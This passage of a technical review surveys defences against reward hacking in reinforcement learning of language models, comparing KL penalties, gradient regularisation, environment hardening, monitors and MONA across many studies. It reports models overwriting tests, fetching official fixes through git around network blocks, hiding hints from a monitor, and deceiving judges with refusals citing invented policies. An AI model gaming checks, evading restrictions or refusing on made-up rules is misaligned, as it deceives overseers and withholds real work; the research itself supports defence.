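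*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the largest possible gain in average reward is β times the Jeffreys divergence (the sum of the KL divergences in both directions) between the reference model and the best policy. It also shows how to calculate this gain before training, using only the reference model. In the example, acceptance can rise from 22% to nearly 100% at β = 0.1 but only to 43% at β = 1, so the stronger penalty gives up almost three-quarters of the possible gain. But the calculation only measures reward, so a developer who doesn't know which accepted answers are exploits still can't tell how much of the gain is real.

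Values of β from different studies are hard to compare, because only the ratio of reward to β matters in the formula. A reward of 3 with β = 0.3 has the same effect as a reward of 1 with β = 0.1.

### A guarantee that is too loose to use

A developer might still want a penalty for the guarantee it offers. Moya and colleagues derive one for idealised training that starts at the reference model and follows the exact gradient:

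change in hack probability ≤ √(K/2), where K ≤ (1 − a₀)/β

K is the KL divergence from the reference model, and a₀ is the share of responses that the verifier accepts at the start. The training objective limits K because reward can rise by at most 1 − a₀, and the penalty, β times K, can't exceed the reward gained.

In the example above, a₀ is 0.22. At β = 1, the bound allows the hack probability to change by up to 62 percentage points, although it rises by only two under the best policy. At β = 0.1, the bound exceeds 100 points, so it doesn't limit the change. Guaranteeing a change of no more than ten points would require β = 39, at which the best policy solves the problem 20.4% of the time, up from 20% before training.

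The bound also limits the size of the change regardless of its direction. If a policy has learned to prefer correct answers more strongly than the reference model does, pulling it back towards the reference makes it worse.

### Why real training departs from the formula

The formula treats each prompt separately, but a language model uses the same parameters for all of them, so training on one prompt can change the probabilities for another. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) shows that this sharing can make exploits rarer or more common than the formula predicts.

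Consider a wrong answer that the model is equally likely to give on every problem, and suppose the verifier accepts it on a share u of them. Let V be the model's pass rate, the same on all problems. An accepted response then has an advantage of 1 − V and a rejected one has −V, leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If each problem's update affects the wrong answer everywhere, the net push on it is

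u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

When the model's pass rate is 50%, training makes a type of wrong answer more likely if it passes on 80% of problems and less likely if it passes on 10%. The threshold between these outcomes rises as the model improves, so training can amplify an exploit early on and suppress it later.

Li and colleagues tested this with a transformer of 101,706 parameters and 64 multiplication problems, such as 7 × 8. The model answered with two digits, so the researchers could calculate the probability of all 100 possible responses at every training step. They first taught the model to solve some problems well and others badly, and mixed in a few examples of wrong answers that the verifier would accept. The verifier accepted exactly one wrong answer for each problem, and the researchers varied how many problems shared the same one.

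| Setting | Exploits among accepted answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.8% | 44.1% |
| Each wrong answer works on one problem | 2.5% | 97.4% |
| One wrong answer works on all 64 | 16.0% | 84.0% |

These are averages over ten runs per setting, without a KL penalty. When a wrong answer worked on only one problem, training on the other 63 taught the model not to give it. The result for the wrong answer that worked on every problem is less clear, because the exploit share ranged from 2% to 56% between runs. With a learning rate three times as high, that share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points, while exploits that worked on one problem still declined. At the two highest learning rates, exploits that worked on one problem also became more common.

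To check that shared parameters were responsible, Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the model. The number of problems that accepted a wrong answer then made almost no difference. The simple threshold is only a rough guide. A version that allowed for differences between problems predicted the direction of other problems' effect in 93% of averaged cases but only 70% of individual cases.

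They then added a KL penalty to the setting where each wrong answer worked on one problem. Raising β to 0.3 returned the exploit share to its level before training, as the formula predicts, and so undid the decline that training had produced by itself. Accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. Exploits probably replaced most of the lost correct answers, since an exploit share of around 13% accounts for much of the drop.

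A penalty of this kind helps only if the reference model has a better mix of correct answers and exploits than training would otherwise reach. Overwriting a test function works on every problem, so it resembles the wrong answer that all 64 problems accept, and little in training makes it less frequent. Li and colleagues suggest this may be why the *Countdown-Code* models amplified their edits to the test file so strongly. They haven't measured the effect in a language model, where an exploit can take many forms, whereas theirs was always the same two digits.

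If they are right, a developer gains more by fixing the errors that a model repeats across problems than by constraining the whole policy. In another experiment, two patches to the verifier each removed one accepted wrong answer per problem, so a count of the verifier's errors would have rated them as equally good. Removing the wrong answer that was accepted on every problem led to an accuracy of 98.7%, while removing the 64 separate ones led to 90.9%. At the higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 points.

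### A penalty that stops hacking on coding problems

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a coding comparison that covers the case where a penalty should do best. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medium and hard LeetCode problems with the run_tests() loophole. The loophole works on every problem, and the untrained model didn't use it in the evaluation. Training lasted 200 updates, with 16 rollouts for each of 16 prompts.

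The system prompt during training described the model as an expert Python programmer. The researchers evaluated the models under that prompt and three others: no system prompt, "You are a helpful assistant", and an instruction not to hack. The averages below, taken over all four prompts, are calculated from their results.

| Training method | Accuracy, training prompt | Accuracy, four-prompt average | Hacking, four-prompt average |
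|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 39.5% | 0% |
| GRPO without a penalty | 45.4% | 44.0% | 50% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 40.7% | 40.3% | 0% |
| Persona-preserving regularisation | 44.2% | 44.2% | below 0.1% |

The KL penalty stopped the hacking entirely, but accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model under every prompt. The average gain was 0.8 points, compared with 4.5 for ordinary GRPO. Inoculation prompting, which openly permits the exploit during training, led to lower accuracy than the KL penalty and more hacking, at rates of 23% to 45%.

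The evidence on hacking is much stronger than the evidence on accuracy. There were 150 test problems, so 4.5 points is about seven problems, and the accuracy of ordinary GRPO varied between runs with a standard deviation of up to 6.3 points. Without a system prompt, ordinary GRPO was no more accurate than the untrained model, so there was no gain for the penalty to preserve. The comparison also lacks a run with the loophole closed. Half of the unpenalised model's responses were hacks, and it might have learned more if it had been unable to hack. If so, the penalty reduces capability by more than the table shows.

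Zhao and colleagues report only one weight for the ordinary penalty, so a weaker penalty might have preserved more accuracy. But small penalties did not reliably prevent hacking in *SimHack*, or in Golechha and colleagues' experiments, where the prompts described the exploits. Nobody has yet measured both hacking and accuracy across a full range of β on one coding task.

The formula for the best policy implies that a penalty of β = 0.05 would still let the model pass almost every training problem it can sometimes solve. The penalty probably lowered accuracy so much because it slowed learning, and 200 updates were too few to make up for that. If so, a longer run might recover more accuracy, but it would also give the exploit more time to spread.

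Their own method, *persona-preserving regularisation*, penalises the policy's distance from the starting model only on responses it writes with no system prompt. The policy trains under the programmer prompt and can change freely there. The idea is that a language model has a default character that influences its behaviour under every prompt, so protecting that character should keep an exploit from becoming a general habit.

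This explains why hacking wouldn't spread to other prompts, but hacking also disappeared under the training prompt, where no penalty applied. Zhao and colleagues suggest that anchoring the default character makes exploits less likely everywhere, so training has fewer of them to reinforce. They didn't test this directly. In a separate experiment, they trained the model on worked examples of hacking, and the same kind of anchoring did not reduce hacking under the training prompt. The method may therefore work by making a rare exploit harder to discover, and it would offer little protection once the model has learned the exploit well.

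The method did not need a finely tuned weight. Hacking stayed at or below 0.7% under the four ordinary prompts across weights from 0.01 to 1, and larger weights mainly reduced accuracy. When a prompt explicitly invited the model to exploit the loophole, the model still did so in 7.6% of responses at the lowest weight.

### Exact checkers and judge models

The penalty looks better when the reward is easy to exploit. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems. In some runs, a program checked the answer against the known solution. In others, a 1.5-billion-parameter judge model scored the response from 1 to 5, and policies learned to get undeserved high scores with large numbers of brackets and invented HTML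 tags. The table gives the share of test problems solved correctly.

| Training | 0.5B, checker | 1.5B, checker | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |

With the judge, the larger model's accuracy fell to 1.9% without a penalty and reached 55.5% with one. With the exact checker, there was little for the penalty to prevent, and it lowered the smaller model's accuracy by about eight points.

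These runs come close to separating a defence's two losses, because the checker closes the judge's loopholes on the same problems. The larger model finished 17.4 points lower with the judge and the penalty than with the checker and no penalty. If the penalty lowers the score as much with the judge as with the checker, it accounts for only half a point of that gap. The rest would come from the judge's errors, including any hacking that the penalty didn't prevent. By the same calculation, the penalty accounts for about eight points of the smaller model's 28-point gap. This split is approximate, because the best penalty weight may differ between the two rewards and the larger model had only one run per setting.

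However, a KL penalty doesn't always help against a judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained Llama-3.1-8B and two other models on general instructions, using judges of up to 14 billion parameters. They left the penalty out of their main runs because they had not seen it improve performance. The policies easily hacked judges that score without reasoning first. These judges' scores kept rising while scores from gpt-oss-120b, the stronger model that had supplied the judges' training data, began to fall.

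Policies trained with judges that reason before scoring also got high scores from gpt-oss-120b, but they had learned to deceive both it and the judges. They refused the request, invented a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and then praised their own refusal. Liu and colleagues measured performance with scores that a policy could raise by deception, so their finding is weak evidence about whether a penalty would have prevented this behaviour.

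### Limiting direction instead of distance

A KL penalty is the same for a useful change as for a harmful one of the same size. Several newer methods let the policy move further from its starting point and try to steer it away from unreliable rewards.

*Gradient regularisation*, the method that Ackermann and colleagues propose, penalises the steepness of the reward around the current policy:

average reward − γ × (length of the reward's gradient)²

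The gradient measures how strongly the average reward responds to small changes in the model's parameters, and γ sets the weight of the penalty. The researchers argue that exploits often sit on narrow peaks in the reward. If a judge rewards a wrong answer only because of one odd arrangement of brackets, a slight change to the response loses the reward, whereas a sound solution would still earn it when reworded slightly. Favouring flat regions should therefore favour accurate rewards.

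The method calculates the gradient at the current parameters and again a small step further along, then uses the difference to correct the update. The extra calculation adds little to the total time. In one set of mathematics runs, it lengthened the update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

On GSM8K with the judge, gradient regularisation reached 41.0% for the smaller model and 67.8% for the larger one, compared with 24.2% and 55.5% for the KL penalty. With the exact checker, it reached 56.2% and 75.7%, slightly better than training with no restraint. One reason is that the reward included points for formatting, and the unrestrained policy concentrated on those.

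The regularisation also helped on MATH, a harder set of problems with an exact checker. A 1.5B model trained with it reached 57.6%, compared with 54.8% for ordinary GRPO. On the problem types that were hardest for the untrained model, ordinary GRPO rose from 11.7% to 15.2% and then fell to 14.3%, while the regularised run ended at 16.2%. The defence did not reduce capability in these experiments.

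Ackermann and colleagues also tested *reference resets*, which periodically make the current policy the new reference model. By the formula for the best policy, each reset multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, so i resets lead to the same final policy as a single run with β/i. In practice, no weaker penalty matched the resets on a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, which suggests that distance isn't all that matters. A larger reward model preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones 78.1% of the time with resets and 62.2% without. They attribute the difference to flatter solutions, which training reaches if it continues after the reward has levelled off.

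The method's weak point is its assumption that exploits are narrow. Their mathematical argument applies to continuous actions rather than text, and they warn that the method could encourage hacking if a wrong behaviour earns a steady reward across many variations. Overwriting run_tests() may well be such a behaviour, since almost any function that runs without an error earns full marks. In a small artificial choice task, Moya and colleagues found that exploits became more common under both gradient regularisation and ordinary training.

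*SignCert-PO* looks for unreliable rewards one response at a time. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, designed it for reward models trained on people's preferences. It estimates how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to flip the sign of a response's advantage:

Δ = |advantage| / distance of the response from the group average

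The distance is measured in the reward model's internal representation of the responses. A small Δ means a slightly different reward model would have pushed the policy the other way. The method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. With ε = 0.2, a response with Δ = 1 keeps 80% of its weight, one with Δ = 0.25 keeps 20%, and one with Δ = 0.1 gets a weight of −1, which reverses its effect on training.

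The table shows how often a stronger model preferred the trained policy's response over a human-written one. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and following general instructions.

| Task and policy | Before RL | Ordinary training | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 72.0% |
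| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% |

On the instruction task, ordinary training made both models worse than they were before training, while SignCert-PO made them better. SignCert-PO did not improve Qwen2.5 1.5B on summaries, where a method that changes how the reward model is trained reached 78.3%. The researchers also chose each method's settings using the stronger model's judgments, which a developer without such a model couldn't do.

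SignCert-PO doesn't replace the KL penalty. With Pythia 1B, quality collapsed at β = 0.001 with or without SignCert-PO. At β = 0.005 and 0.01, SignCert-PO did better than ordinary training with the same penalty. It also needs access to a reward model's final layer, so it can't be used when the reward comes from a test suite. Even with a reward model, it would miss an exploit that the reward model scores highly and with a wide margin, because that exploit's Δ would be large.

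In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), Deng, Huang and colleagues restrict the direction of parameter updates. Training changes large matrices of parameters, and a few dominant directions account for much of the change. In their experiments, these directions shifted considerably more in runs where the model hacked the reward than in clean runs. Their method, *trusted-direction projection*, keeps only the part of each gradient that lies within a set of directions taken from a clean reference. For example, if clean training always moved two parameters by equal amounts, projection would turn a proposed change of 3 and 1 into 2 and 2.

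On mathematical reasoning, the method delayed the use of shortcuts and preserved performance better. It depends on a clean reference, and a skill that requires a direction outside that reference would be as hard to learn as an exploit.

None of these methods can guarantee that it will reduce exploits without also reducing correct answers. Moya and colleagues prove this for any method that uses only the policy and the verifier's rewards. Suppose the verifier accepts two kinds of answer, A and B, and only A is correct. Now suppose there is another task where the verifier gives the same rewards but only B is correct. The method makes identical updates in both tasks, so if it suppresses B in the first, it also suppresses the correct answer in the second.

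Each method therefore relies on an assumption about exploits. For a KL penalty, the assumption is that the reference model rarely uses them; for gradient regularisation, that they occupy narrow peaks; and for SignCert-PO, that the reward model's scores for them are uncertain. A developer needs some knowledge of the likely exploits to choose between the methods.

Checking some of the accepted answers supplies the missing information. Moya and colleagues use these audits to push the policy away from known exploits. They first remove any part of the push that would slow the overall rise in acceptance. They tested this on Qwen2-0.5B with a digit-replacement task whose verifier checked only the last two digits. After ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers raised correctness to 95.2%, and auditing all of them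 raised it to 97.2%. But the audits were always right, and all the exploits were of one simple kind. A real coding task would need auditors who can recognise exploits they haven't seen before.

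## Restricting actions and closing loopholes

The fourth premise is that no targeted measure protects as well as limited exploration while sacrificing less capability. The most direct alternative is to close the loophole, either by removing the file, command or permission that an exploit needs or by changing the scoring so that the exploit earns no reward. The policy can then explore everything else as widely as before. This works well against loopholes that somebody has already found, but finding them takes a lot of work.

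### Rare exploits and impossible ones

Given enough rollouts, a policy will almost certainly sample even a very rare exploit. Removing an action the exploit needs makes its probability zero, however many rollouts are drawn. This difference matters most in large runs. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* training used 1,568 prompts per step with 16 rollouts each, or 25,088 rollouts. An exploit with a one-in-100,000 chance per rollout would turn up about every four steps. With a quarter as many rollouts, it would still turn up about every 16 steps.

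Removing an action also preserves the relative probabilities of the other behaviours. Suppose a policy solves a task 20% of the time, exploits it 2% of the time and otherwise fails. If the exploit is removed and the policy samples from the remaining behaviours, it solves the task 20.4% of the time. A strong KL penalty would have held back correct answers as well as the exploit.

Many restrictions still let the policy attempt the exploit but remove the reward for it. In the earlier toy group of eight rollouts, two solved the problem, one overwrote the tests and five failed. If the verifier runs its own copy of the tests, the overwriting rollout scores 0 and its advantage falls from +1.29 to −0.58. The advantage of each real solution rises from +1.29 to +1.73, so training reinforces these solutions more strongly.

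Designers of older reinforcement learning systems also restricted what agents could do. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of data-centre management, where an agent can act freely but only within a safe envelope. According to the paper, this only works where designers know which actions are dangerous and there are few ways to achieve any given outcome.

### A code-repair agent that can edit its tests

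Suppose an agent has to fix a bug that makes a program misread dates. The bug makes one test fail, and the agent earns reward when every test passes. It can repair the program, change the expected date in the test, or find a copy of the official fix. The last two are exploits, and restricting either one can also block some legitimate work.

| Restriction | Exploit it stops | Legitimate work it can block |
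|---|---|---|
| Make the test files read-only | Changing the expected date | Adding new tests to those files, correcting a faulty test |
| Restore the original tests before scoring | Earning reward from a changed test | Correcting a faulty test |
| Hide the version history | Copying the fix from a later version | Finding out why the code was written that way |
| Cut off the network | Downloading the fix | Installing packages, reading documentation |

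Restoring the original tests is usually better than making them read-only, because the agent can still edit them while it works. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes this approach for training coding agents. But if an original test is wrong, a correct repair will fail it once it is restored, and no restriction on the agent will solve that problem.

Protecting the tests does not stop the agent from looking up the answer. On one bug in the web framework Django, the *Maco-RL* model used the version-control program Git to retrieve the official fix. On another task, it copied the missing code from a build directory. To prevent such lookups, *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) disables Git commands, hides the history and blocks all network connections except to approved services. *MiMo-V2.6* deletes only the history after the version that the agent starts from, and keeps the earlier history, which a programmer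 might legitimately consult.

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how agents got around the obvious restrictions. The developers of this 80-billion-parameter coding model had removed links to online repositories, along with branches and tags that could reveal later versions of the code. As training went on, the agents learned to reconnect to GitHub or download the history with other tools. The developers considered a complete network ban unreasonable because agents need to install packages and read documentation. Instead, they blocked any command containing both a repository link and a word such as "git" or "curl", and told the agent why.

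After inspecting rollouts by hand, they concluded that the block had effectively eliminated the hacking. With it in place, the average number of turns per task rose from 50 to 130 during training, so the agents were still learning to work for longer. But the block only covers commands of a certain form. In *MiMo-V2.6*'s training, agents also found fixes by installing a newer release of the package they were supposed to repair, which requires no repository link.

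A restriction can lower a model's score without reducing its ability. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, 2026), published by the coding-tool company Cursor, examined how Claude Opus 4.8 solved the bug-fixing tasks in SWE-bench Pro. The model had retrieved the fix rather than worked it out in 63% of its successes, which account for about 55 points of its 87.1% score. When Cursor sealed the repositories' history and restricted internet access, the score fell by only 14 points, to 73.0%. The model could apparently solve most of the problems it had been looking up, unless it still had some other access to the answers. If the loophole had been open during training, retrieving fixes would have been rewarded, leaving little incentive to practise solving the problems.

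### What hardening does to hacking and task success

The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* measured how restrictions affect hacking and task success. It gave 13 models a command line, a Python interpreter and access to files. The tasks fell into four families: building a data pipeline, tracing a fault through logs, speeding up a program and reconstructing a data set from scattered files. Each family had six steps, which the models attempted separately or in chains.

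A grader outside the agent's environment recalculated the answers, and a separate set of rules checked the agent's activity for exploits, so a run could be marked both correct and exploitative. In one task, the agent had to find certain request IDs in a 50-megabyte log. OpenAI's o3 instead copied them from a metadata file that already listed them. After the experimenters removed the directory containing that file, o3 solved the task legitimately.

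They tested four kinds of hardening separately and together:

| Environment | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| No hardening | 6.5% |
| Randomised intermediate outputs | 5.2% |
| Checks on each step | 4.4% |
| Reduced file access | 4.1% |
| Protected grader and strict output checks | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

If the four measures acted independently, together they would leave an exploit rate of about 1.3%. The actual rate was lower, so they seem to stop mostly different exploits. Task success was 83.2% without hardening and 82.8% with all four measures, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 83.2% includes some tasks that models completed by cheating, so honest success may not have fallen.

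The benchmark also included two models built on the same base. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on worked examples, had an exploit rate of 0.6%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, had a rate of 13.9%. With about 275 scored attempts per model, these rates correspond to one or two exploits for DeepSeek-V3 and about 38 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The paper also reports rates of 0.4% to 0.8% for DeepSeek-V3 within each task family, but samples of this size could not produce such small rates, so the breakdown deserves little weight.

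The two models differed in all their training after the base model, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, let alone of exploration. It does suggest that a policy may start its next training run with a strong tendency to exploit loopholes, though closing them would still work in that run.

Harder tasks made hacking more common even though the available exploits stayed the same. When the median number of tool calls in an honest solution rose from 12 to 23, all 13 models hacked more. Claude Sonnet 4.5's hacking rate rose from 0% to 1.8%, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's from 13.9% to 22.3%. A developer who checks an environment only with easy tasks may therefore miss loopholes that models would exploit on harder ones.

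### Hardening a large training run

*MiMo-V2.6* describes hardening at a much larger scale. Xiaomi trained two models, Pro with 1.02 trillion parameters and Flash with 310 billion, mainly on coding tasks. Before training, the developers deleted build logs, leftover patches, compiled files and caches that could contain solutions. They also restricted network access, but kept the outside packages that agents needed to rebuild the software offline.

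The developers then used a *hack agent*, a model instructed to look for exploits in the cleaned environments. It found many that had not appeared in earlier training and that the cleaning had missed. They kept closing these loopholes and rerunning the agent until it found no working exploit in any environment.

They kept auditing rollouts during training. For most coding tasks, a grader model also compared all the attempts at a problem and, if it confirmed that one relied on a leaked answer, set that attempt's reward to zero before the advantages were calculated. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout both runs, but 2% of a 25,088-rollout batch is about 500 per step, so the screening had not made exploits impossible. The true share may be higher, since this figure includes only the hacks the grader caught.

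Performance still improved considerably. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software projects, Pro rose from 58.4 to 72.6 and Flash from 48.7 to 65.7. Xiaomi did not report a matching run without the safeguards, so we can't tell from these gains whether the safeguards reduced capability. The safeguards also made training more expensive. Grading took 12.7% of the $2.6 million spent on Pro's reinforcement learning, or about $330,000, although the grader also ranked solutions by quality.

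A 2026 analysis by the evaluation company Vals.ai, "Two-Thirds of MiMo v2.6's Coding Tasks Leak the Answer", casts some doubt on how thorough the cleaning was. If the title's claim is true of the environments used in training, the hack agent missed many leaks.

### Models keep trying closed loopholes

A restriction can block an exploit without stopping the model from attempting it. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave finished coding models 20 difficult problems from Linux and two other large software projects. Gui had removed later versions of the code and blocked the network. Nearly every model still looked for the answer on some problems, mostly the harder ones. When asked to fix a video decoder, for example, MiMo-V2.6-Flash tried to download the official code, tested the network block and searched the whole filesystem.

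Gui's broad definition of cheating includes looking through installed software. One task was to repair a build script that could not find a library, and Gui accepts that inspecting installed packages was reasonable there. This was the only task on which Claude Opus 4.8 did anything that met the definition. Hiding the installed packages would have stopped the suspicious searches but made the repair harder.

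Gui believes that models learned to search for answers in training environments that leaked them. Training in a sealed environment may not remove the habit, because GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If an agent looks for a leaked answer, finds nothing and then solves the problem honestly, training reinforces the failed search too. The agent would then still have the habit in an environment with an open loophole.

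### Exploits that take several steps

Some exploits consist of steps that each look acceptable, so there is no single action to block. *MONA*, short for *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*, changes how much credit each step receives. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it:

credit = reward now + expected later rewards

MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgment of whether the action will help:

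credit = reward now + approval

The overseer approves an action without seeing its outcome. The policy can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look useful to the overseer in advance.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on Gemini 1.5 Flash with two-step programming tasks. The model first wrote tests, which a judge model scored for correctness but not for coverage. It then wrote a program and was rewarded for passing its own tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that thorough and trivial tests both score 1, but the program passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training credits the first step with the total reward, 1.6 for thorough tests and 2 for trivial ones, so the model learns to write trivial tests, whereas MONA credits the first step with 1 in either case.

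In ten runs with each method, ordinary training earned more reward than MONA, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests. The MONA models also sampled the multi-step exploit, but training did not reinforce it, so MONA doesn't need to restrict exploration.

In another experiment, the model had to remove an applicant's nationality from a loan application and then decide on the loan using only the rewritten text. The experimenters had made nationality a perfect predictor of the correct decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the rewritten text, and a monitor missed the hints. A model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without that information.

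The drawback is that the policy can't learn a good strategy if the overseer fails to recognise its value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016 and expert players first took for a mistake. In a small grid puzzle, letting the agent optimise over more steps tended to improve its performance but also made hacking more likely. Their programming experiment does not measure the capability cost as defined here, because it compares MONA with ordinary training on the flawed reward, not with training on good tests.

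The overseer also has to judge the plan rather than its results. When the experimenters based approval on how a frozen copy of the model completed the loan task, the hidden hints returned. MONA doesn't prevent exploits that take a single step, such as overwriting run_tests() in one response. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they consider better monitoring more suitable.

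### Giving the model a legitimate way out

An agent may cheat because a faulty test leaves it no honest way to pass. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) tested whether agents would report the fault if given a tool to do so. She used nine programming problems whose checkers rejected valid solutions or contained wrong data. Eight models attempted each problem five times under each condition, with or without the reporting tool and with or without a written policy against cheating. A further condition added only a brief instruction to the prompt.

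| Condition | Hacking rate |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 23.6% |
| Brief instruction | 16.9% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Reporting tool and written policy | 5.3% |

With both the tool and the policy, six of the eight models stopped hacking entirely, and all the remaining cases came from two Gemini models. The eight models solved 50.6% of problems without any intervention and 52.5% with both, so there was no sign that the interventions reduced capability. The reports were also useful for repairing the tasks, since 153 of 154 correctly identified the fault.

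Part of the effect probably comes from the prompt's wording, which told agents that reporting was always preferable to gaming the tests. The experiment can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of this advice. Gomez also counted any change to a test file as a hack. Of the 193 hacks in the four main conditions, 70 came with a correct solution, much like the case of the code-repair agent that corrects a faulty test. Nine problems are also too few to show how well the method would work elsewhere.

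Gomez did not train any models. In training, using the tool would need its own reward. If a report gets no reward and a hack gets full reward, GRPO will train the policy to hack instead of reporting. If every report is rewarded, the policy can learn to report faults that don't exist. Someone would therefore have to check the reports, though this may be easier than searching for the faults without them.

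### Loopholes that nobody has found

Restrictions only work on loopholes that developers know about, and large training runs use so many environments that checking them all is difficult. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was building training environments faster than it could check them, and that reward hacks and misconfigurations "started outpacing our ability to filter or fix them".

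In April, the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It found problems, including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, in more than 10% of the environments in use, and reinstated those environments only after repairs. This still did not catch every problem, and human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

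Some exploits don't depend on an action developers can remove. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had been adding excessive disclaimers to its answers to gain a reward meant to encourage honesty. Blocking disclaimers would also have blocked honest ones, so the company had to change the environments. In a later assessment of security incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

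## Penalising, screening or reframing exploits during training

A developer who hasn't found a loophole can't close it, but may still recognise the cheating it produces. The policy can then sample as freely as before, while the developer changes what it learns from suspicious rollouts. This reduces capability only slightly if the monitor flags exploits reliably, but ordinary monitors often don't. Another method, *inoculation prompting*, lets the policy learn the exploit but is meant to keep the habit from spreading beyond the training tasks.

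### One group of rollouts under each method

A *penalty* lowers a rollout's reward when the monitor fires. *Screening* drops the flagged rollout before the algorithm calculates advantages, so the rollout has no effect on the reward-driven update. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, propose a further method called *advantage modification*. It scores how closely the model's internal activity resembles a general idea of taking shortcuts. If a rollout's score is above its group's average, the method multiplies the reward by

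1 − α·σ(z)

Here z is how many standard deviations the score is above the average, and σ(z) is a curve that rises from 0.5 at z = 0 towards 1. Wu and Tang set the strength, α, to 2.

The table applies each method to the earlier toy group of two solutions, one exploit and five failures. It assumes that the monitor flags only the exploit and the other seven rollouts have the same low shortcut score.

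| Method | Advantage of each solution | Advantage of the exploit | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Penalty of 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Penalty of 2 | +1.46 | −1.88 | −0.21 |
| Screening | +1.58 | no update | −0.63 |
| Advantage modification | +1.51 | −1.77 | −0.25 |

If the penalty equals the reward for passing, an exploit earns the same reward as an ordinary failure. Doubling the penalty pushes the policy away from the exploit much more strongly, but reinforces legitimate solutions slightly less. Screening neither rewards nor discourages the exploit.

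Penalties and screening also differ in how false alarms affect training. Suppose the monitor flags the exploit and one of the two correct solutions. With a penalty of 1, the flagged correct solution gets an advantage of −0.38, so training discourages correct code, whereas with screening the policy only loses an example to learn from.

### When cheating stops paying

A penalty can only work if it makes cheating less rewarding than honest work. In the coding task built by Wong and colleagues, the standard penalty is 3.0, the same as the reward for passing the tests. With the 0.5 for compiling, a hack earns 0.5 if the monitor catches it and 3.5 if it doesn't. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, the average is

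0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

When hacking starts to spread, about 35% of honest attempts succeed. If the monitor wrongly penalises one honest attempt in ten, trying to solve the problem earns an average of

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Honest work pays better in this case, but the same calculation favours cheating when the monitor is less accurate:

| Monitor accuracy | Average reward for hacking | Average reward for trying |
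|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 70% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.05 |
| No monitor | 3.50 | 1.55 |

The two rewards are equal when the monitor is 82.5% accurate. A monitor that is right half the time penalises hacks and honest attempts equally often, so cheating still earns the full 1.95 more than honest attempts.

With a penalty of 3, the monitor must be more accurate to deter hacking on hard problems. At 90% accuracy, hacking still has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt on any problem that the policy solves less than 20% of the time. On a problem it never solves, the expected reward is 0.8 for a hack and 0.2 for an honest attempt. Raising the penalty to 4 would make the hack worse than the honest attempt, at −0.1 against 0.1, but each false alarm would then do more damage.

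### How monitors performed in training

Wong and colleagues tested these methods on Qwen3-4B, with ten differently seeded runs per setting. They counted a coding run as hacked if exploits outnumbered correct answers, or if the share of correct answers fell below half its level before training. A sampling temperature of 0.7 and a KL penalty of 0.001 already restrained exploration slightly, but without a monitor, all ten runs on the standard problems still counted as hacked.

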